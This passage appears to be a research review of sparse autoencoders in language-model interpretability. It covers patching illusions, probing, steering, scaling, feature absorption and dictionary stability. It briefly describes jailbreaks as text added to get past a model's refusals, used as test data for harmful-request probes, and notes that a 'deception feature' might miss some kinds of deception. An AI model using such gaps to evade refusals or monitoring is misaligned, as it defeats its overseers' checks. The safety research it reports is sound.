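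Patching from A into B along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 changes the output. The projections of A and B onto v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 times v, which is (1, 1), and the patched activation is (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now active, although neither sentence normally activates it. The diagonal only combines the first coordinate, which differs between the sentences but doesn't affect the output, with the second, which affects the output but is the same for both sentences. The patch nevertheless makes the diagonal look as though it carries the information.

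Makelov and colleagues found such directions in the MLP layers of GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. An MLP layer has more neurons than outputs, so many directions in its neuron activations don't affect later computation.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling this an illusion. The test removes the part of a direction that later layers ignore, then checks whether the patch still works. Wu and colleagues applied it to a direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine, in their own toy network, and the direction's effect fell by 80%. They also thought the evidence from real models was weak, because patches on the MLP layers produced the intended name at most 4.2% of the time. Their objection weakens the test more than it weakens the arithmetic, which still shows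 that a patch can create an activation the model would not produce by itself.

The 2023 SAE experiment is less exposed to this problem than methods that search for the direction that changes the output most. It patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues argue the problem is less likely, and its directions came from training an autoencoder to reconstruct activations. However, ACDC selected features by their effect on the output, and no separate analysis confirmed that Pythia-410M normally uses those features. The patching results therefore show only that editing the features is an effective way to change the model's output.

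### Detecting concepts

If dictionary features correspond to what a model represents, they should also help with practical tasks such as probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from the model's activations. A classifier that uses a few interpretable features might need less data than an ordinary linear probe, which uses the whole activation, and it might be less easily misled by accidental patterns.

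Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The alternatives were five standard classifiers trained on the original activations. To avoid selecting a method by its test results, the researchers chose the best one on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, then compared the two choices on test data.

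With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. On average, SAEs did not help when data was scarce, the classes were unbalanced, some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data, although the researchers had expected them to help more in these conditions. One feature for the phrase "living room" had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the French translation, because it was not active on the French phrase.

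Kantamneni and colleagues also explain some earlier positive results. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the probes used each feature's maximum over the whole prompt, but the baselines still used only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the figure fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they call these results "substantially more negative" than those in their earlier post.

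In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task with more obvious safety value, detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training and test data came from different collections. Both included jailbreaks, which are harmful requests with text added to get past the model's refusals, and harmless requests that looked harmful. The test set used kinds of jailbreak that were absent from the training set.

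Linear probes had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new distribution. Probes with a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and did well on similar data but distinctly worse on the new distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Reconstruction error was part of the problem, since linear probes trained on the SAE's output also transferred worse than those trained on the original activations.

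The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of several disappointing results from different groups, and said that the probing experiment alone would not have been enough. Smith and colleagues wrote that the field had probably over-invested in SAEs, though they did not consider them useless.

### Steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, so it is closer to the 2023 patching experiment than probing is. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares ways of making a model answer in a chosen language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. Each method's score is the harmonic mean of how often its answers are in the right language and how relevant they are to the question, so a method must do well on both to score highly.

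| Method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average score |
|---|---|
| Difference of mean activations | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
| Prompting, instruction in English | 67.7 |
| Prompting, instruction in the target language | 67.3 |
| Linear probe direction | 48.6 |
| Difference of mean SAE features | 42.3 |

The methods with results of 84.5 and 42.3 both compute the average difference between two languages and add it during generation, one in the residual stream and the other among the SAE's features. But the best settings used layer 20 for the residual stream and layer 25 for the SAE, and SAEs were available for only some layers. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, the comparison therefore shows that one complete procedure beat another, but not that the SAE caused the difference.

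Better interpretability scores would not necessarily close the gap. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them by an automated interpretability score and by how well their features steered the model. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in roughly 65% of pairs. When they used only the features that most changed the model's next-token predictions, steering improved considerably and the correlation disappeared. Among the features that steer best, then, a clear description is little indication of how well a feature controls the model.

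### Replies and remaining uses

Sam Marks replied to the DeepMind team that sparse probing is a poor test of whether an SAE decomposes activations well. Marks argued that even with a perfect decomposition into understandable concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of them might not generalise better than one that uses the whole activation. On this view, the experiments tested the general idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, and the negative result is evidence against interpretability on that task more than against SAEs in particular. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even the model's true features might give only a mild advantage.

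A member of the DeepMind team answered that a close result would have been acceptable, but a clear gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concept. This inference is reasonable as a judgement of the SAEs' usefulness but weaker as a judgement of their decomposition, because harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts that the model never represents as a single concept.

Marks thought it was a fairer test to let a person read the features and decide which ones a classifier may use. Sparse Feature Circuits had done this with a classifier that predicted people's professions partly from their gender. The researchers removed the gender-related features without needing labelled data that separated gender from profession. The simpler method of deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task. Marks accepted that this made the result less impressive but still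 expected the approach to matter where nobody can collect data that isolates the unwanted behaviour. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common if researchers put comparable effort into creating the data.

Both sides saw more promise in discovery, where the researcher does not know in advance what to look for. The DeepMind team noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless training set contained questions, so a probe could have told the two apart by detecting question marks. The team removed this and similar clues before the final comparison, and removing them probably helped the linear probes as well.

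Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features in the same way on a dataset of human and AI-written text. A feature active mainly on punctuation led them to discover that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. Another feature helped expose wrong labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In both cases, an ordinary logistic regression led to the same discovery. On the mislabelled sentences, though, the single SAE feature classified grammaticality considerably better than the regression.

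Auditing, the search for hidden problems in a model, has a similar record. Smith and colleagues list it among the more promising uses of SAEs, but Marks reports that in an auditing exercise, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to them. SAEs are useful in such work partly because they are convenient. Public collections already include descriptions of many features, and an SAE can identify several patterns in a dataset at once, whereas a linear probe finds a single direction.

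## Claim three: the method resolves superposition and scales

According to the 2023 paper's abstract, a "scalable, unsupervised method" can resolve superposition. This could mean that researchers can train SAEs on much larger models, that a dictionary captures everything in an activation, or that its features are the ones the model uses. Later work supports the first interpretation far better than the other two.

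### Training larger SAEs

The cost of scaling was a serious worry at first. In 2022, researchers at Conjecture found weak evidence that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream held over 100,000 features. They warned that extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training those models. Sharkey later regretted publishing the feature estimate because many readers made too much of it.

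In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI both trained SAEs on production models. Anthropic used Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized model at the time, and Huben welcomed the report as a demonstration that the approach finds interpretable features at that scale. At OpenAI, Gao et al. trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, as described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Cunningham et al.'s main dictionaries for Pythia-70M had 1,024 features and were trained on at most 50 million activations.

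By then, researchers had untied the weights and looked for alternatives to the sparsity penalty, which makes feature strengths too low. In a one-feature example from a commenter on Conjecture's post, the true strength is 2 and the loss for an estimate x is (x − 2)² + x, which is lowest at x = 1.5. The top-K SAEs that Gao and colleagues used have no such penalty.

The penalty also contributes to dead features. Once a feature stops activating on any input, it receives no gradient and cannot recover. In a February 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers described a constant struggle with the penalty "killing off features before they find a useful direction". A later recipe published there sets the initial biases so that roughly 10,000 features activate on each input. It also starts the encoder as a scaled copy of the decoder, so the weights begin tied but diverge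 during training. Gao and colleagues made other changes that left few dead features even in their largest dictionaries, and their measures of feature quality generally improved with size.

### How much a dictionary captures

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledged that their dictionaries lost information. When they replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the loss rose by ln(40/25), or about 0.47 nats per token. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct next token fell from 4% to 2.5%.

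Dead features made the method harder to apply to MLP layers. Beyond the early layers, the dictionaries sometimes had no more features in use than the layer had neurons, so those dictionaries could not resolve superposition. Cunningham and colleagues conceded that their training process could not reliably produce dictionaries with enough features in use.

When Cunningham et al. announced the paper, they said they had not found all the features. They thought that either better methods might find the rest, or the model might not represent some features linearly. They also worried about diminishing returns, because if every thousand new features only halved the remaining error, no finite dictionary would eliminate it.

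Riggs, publishing as Logan Smith, later helped to test these explanations. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the reconstruction error of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They first tried to predict the error from the original activation with a linear map. If an SAE missed only one direction, its error would be the activation's component along that direction, which a linear map can predict perfectly. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE.

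The rest, which they call nonlinear error, stayed at about the same fraction of the activation's variance in the middle layers of Gemma as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, provided that the number of active features was similar. SAEs trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed their target less accurately and learned less interpretable features than SAEs trained on the linear part. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstructed the same passages poorly.

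Larger dictionaries find missing features, but size alone may not remove all of the error. Some of what remains could come from nonlinear features, but an encoder that picks poor feature strengths would also leave errors that a linear map cannot predict. Engels and colleagues searched for better strengths for each activation, and this nonlinear error fell only slightly, so poor encoding is unlikely to be its main cause.

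Better reconstruction also doesn't necessarily mean better features. In the discussion of *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a co-author of the 2023 paper, apparently Ewart, argued that the goal was not simply to make the autoencoder as expressive as possible. The co-author cited Anthropic's finding that FISTA, an algorithm that searches for sparse strengths step by step, produced worse dictionaries than SAEs.

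### Features that need more than one direction

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that a single direction cannot describe. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible because they are independent, and dog breed is reducible because its alternatives do not occur together.

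"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped SAE features with similar directions and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay on a circle in the right order. A circle makes adding days simple. If day k sits at an angle of 2πk/7, then adding two days means rotating by 4π/7, and Saturday plus two is Monday without a special rule. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B supported the idea that these models use the circles for such sums.

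The circle lies in a plane, so it is still linear in a broad sense, and an SAE can reconstruct it. But using two directions to cover the plane would require both to be active at once. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the SAE tends to learn many features that each cover part of the circle. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* calls the extreme case shattering, where every point has its own feature, and contrasts it with compact capture, where a few shared features act as coordinates. With shattering, a list of features would include Monday and Tuesday but not the circular order that the model uses to add days.

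The circle itself is disputed. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines it in Llama-3.1-8B, using 6,720 prompts that are ambiguous between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves."

### Whether dictionaries agree

In 2022, Conjecture's researchers compared dictionaries of different sizes. They reasoned that dictionaries that have found the true features should agree with each other, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. A dictionary that is too small would have to merge features or leave some out, and a larger one would not contain the same merged directions. Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary reaches the right size. The researchers found this peak in their toy data, but no clear peak in their language model.

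Cunningham and Riggs got a more encouraging result in 2023 on the 128-neuron MLP layer of their small transformer. For each feature in a dictionary, they found the most similar feature in a larger dictionary. Most features in a dictionary of 512 had an almost identical counterpart. Most features in a dictionary of 2,048 did not, but many of the unmatched features were never active, and there were still more close matches than in the dictionary of 512. The unmatched features had similarities of about 0.25 to 0.4, which Huben showed by simulation to be typical of random directions. The sharp division between the two groups suggested that there was a particular set of features to find.

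In the 2023 paper, Cunningham and colleagues themselves took the smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as some evidence against a single correct decomposition.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the others.

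Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 on a detection test, although the closest feature in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable features that another would find, which is a problem for any plan that relies on a complete list of features to guarantee safety.

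The 2023 method does better on this test than its successors. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty agreed more across seeds than top-K SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reports that training on GPT-2 was robust across two seeds. Larger dictionaries agreed less, so increasing their size did not make them converge on the same features.

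The disagreement looks less damaging in light of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), in which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 top-K SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. Under a looser test that compared only decoder directions, a feature reappeared on average in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

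Although the unstable features differed individually from run to run, together they spanned similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs often find the same region of activation space but represent it with different axes, much as two people could draw different pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper. This would be expected for features like the weekday circle, which have no natural single directions. The shared subspaces support the idea that SAEs find something real in the model, but not that each dictionary feature is one of the model's own units.

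### How sparsity can produce the wrong features

Dictionaries could also agree and still be wrong, because the true features don't always give the lowest loss. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a feature in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead and supplied the information about the first letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature's direction, deleting that feature no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the letter.

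They call this feature absorption, and arithmetic shows why it happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length one at right angles, and the word "short" has both at strength 1. Two separate features reconstruct the word with a penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature along the diagonal reconstructs it equally well with strength √2, so the penalty is proportional to only about 1.41. The loss is therefore lower if the diagonal feature represents the word "short" and the general "starts with S" feature stays off.

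Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only in the presence of another. They then found absorption in every one of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not solve it. They worry that someone might rely on a deception feature, for example, that fails to activate on particular kinds of deception, with no sign of this in its strongest examples.

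The same incentive can merge independent features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, so that a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. This is sparser but hides the fact that colour and shape vary independently.

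Sharkey is a co-author of that study, which tests whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning features that are unique, complete and indivisible. To test completeness, the researchers inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information entirely. To test indivisibility, they trained a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions. It split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

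The Einstein result is weaker evidence about the model than about the dictionary. The second SAE also has a sparsity objective, and the model may still use a direction as a whole even if it can be split into meaningful parts. But the result undermines the assumption that a larger dictionary gets closer to basic units. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

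### Tests with known features

The true features are known in synthetic data, so researchers can check whether an SAE recovers them. The 2022 toy experiment, in which an SAE recovered almost all the true features, had only twice as many features as dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues made the test harder, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

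| Type of SAE | Features equally common | Some features much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 99.9% recovered | 43% recovered |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none recovered | 7–9% recovered |

BatchTopK shares its budget of active features across a batch of inputs, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries. When features occurred with unequal frequencies, which is more realistic, all four types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered almost exclusively the most common features. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong, as Conjecture's researchers had feared.

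The top-K result shows that the equal-frequency problem was solvable, so the other three failed because of their design or training. Korznikov and colleagues did not include the 2023 ReLU design in this test, and real activations may be easier or harder than random directions. The experiment therefore gives reason for caution about using reconstruction to measure success, but it does not estimate how many features SAEs find in language models.

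Other synthetic results depend just as strongly on the assumptions. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with 128 true features in which a top-K SAE recovered 98.4% of them with K = 20 but only 23.4% with K = 50. An alternative method, which assigns groups of features to target frequencies, recovered all of them when the targets covered the right range but only 3.9% when they did not. With a real model, nobody knows the right settings in advance. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* points out that SAEs also make assumptions about geometry. ReLU SAEs assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest, while top-K SAEs rely on differences in angle.

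### Repairs and a more modest interpretation

Several newer designs try to correct these faults. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smaller dictionaries must reconstruct the activation without the larger ones. A general feature such as "starts with S" must therefore work even when the feature for "short" is unavailable, which should discourage absorption. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, however, this design only shifted recovery slightly towards features of medium frequency, and it missed some of the most common ones. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from features that had recurred across many runs. These were more stable than ordinary SAEs and explained nearly as much variance, but stable features can still reflect an error that every run shares, such as absorption.

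Another response is to expect less of the features. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's output as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", one of many ways to divide activations into categories. Huben explored a similar idea in *SAEs you can see* (2024), using points on a plane that fell into visible clusters. Each SAE could activate only one feature per point, so it worked as a clustering algorithm, assigning each point to the cluster of its active feature. Clusters can be useful for exploring a model even if the model does not compute with them, but finding them achieves much less than resolving superposition.

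### What the authors did next

Huben had already tested the method on a model with a known internal representation. OthelloGPT is a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, and linear probes can read the state of the board from its activations. In early 2024 Huben trained a version of it and found 180 board features, such as "this square is empty", that probes could detect with an AUROC above 0.9. An SAE of the 2023 design, with 1,024 features, had only nine that met the same threshold as detectors, all for empty squares. Using earlier layers and untied weights raised the number to 33.

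Huben's OthelloGPT made illegal moves about 5% of the time, far more often than the original, and one commenter thought the SAEs needed much more training. But another group reported very similar results with the original model. Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, objected that "you don't get to pick the ontology", since a model may not use board squares as its basic features even though people do. Huben agreed but considered this part of the problem, because an SAE can find many interpretable features and still miss the ones a person is looking for.

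*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) judges SAEs more favourably on this task. It compares them with linear probes on OthelloGPT and concludes that SAEs give more robust insight into how features combine, while probes mainly detect what is useful for classification. Riggs worked on turning board games into a general test. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) proposes evaluating SAEs on models trained on chess and Othello, where researchers can specify in advance which features a good dictionary should contain.

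Sharkey, who supervised the 2023 project, came to doubt that SAEs find the features that matter most to a network's computation. In a later comment on the Conjecture post, Sharkey wrote that SAEs find directions that are separable in the activations, that these are probably too fine-grained, and that they do not explain how features interact. Sharkey still expected SAEs to remain central to the field for the foreseeable future. Sharkey has since worked on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights rather than its activations into simple components that add up to the original network. Ideally, only a few components matter on any one input. The first versions, published in 2025, dealt mainly with toy models.
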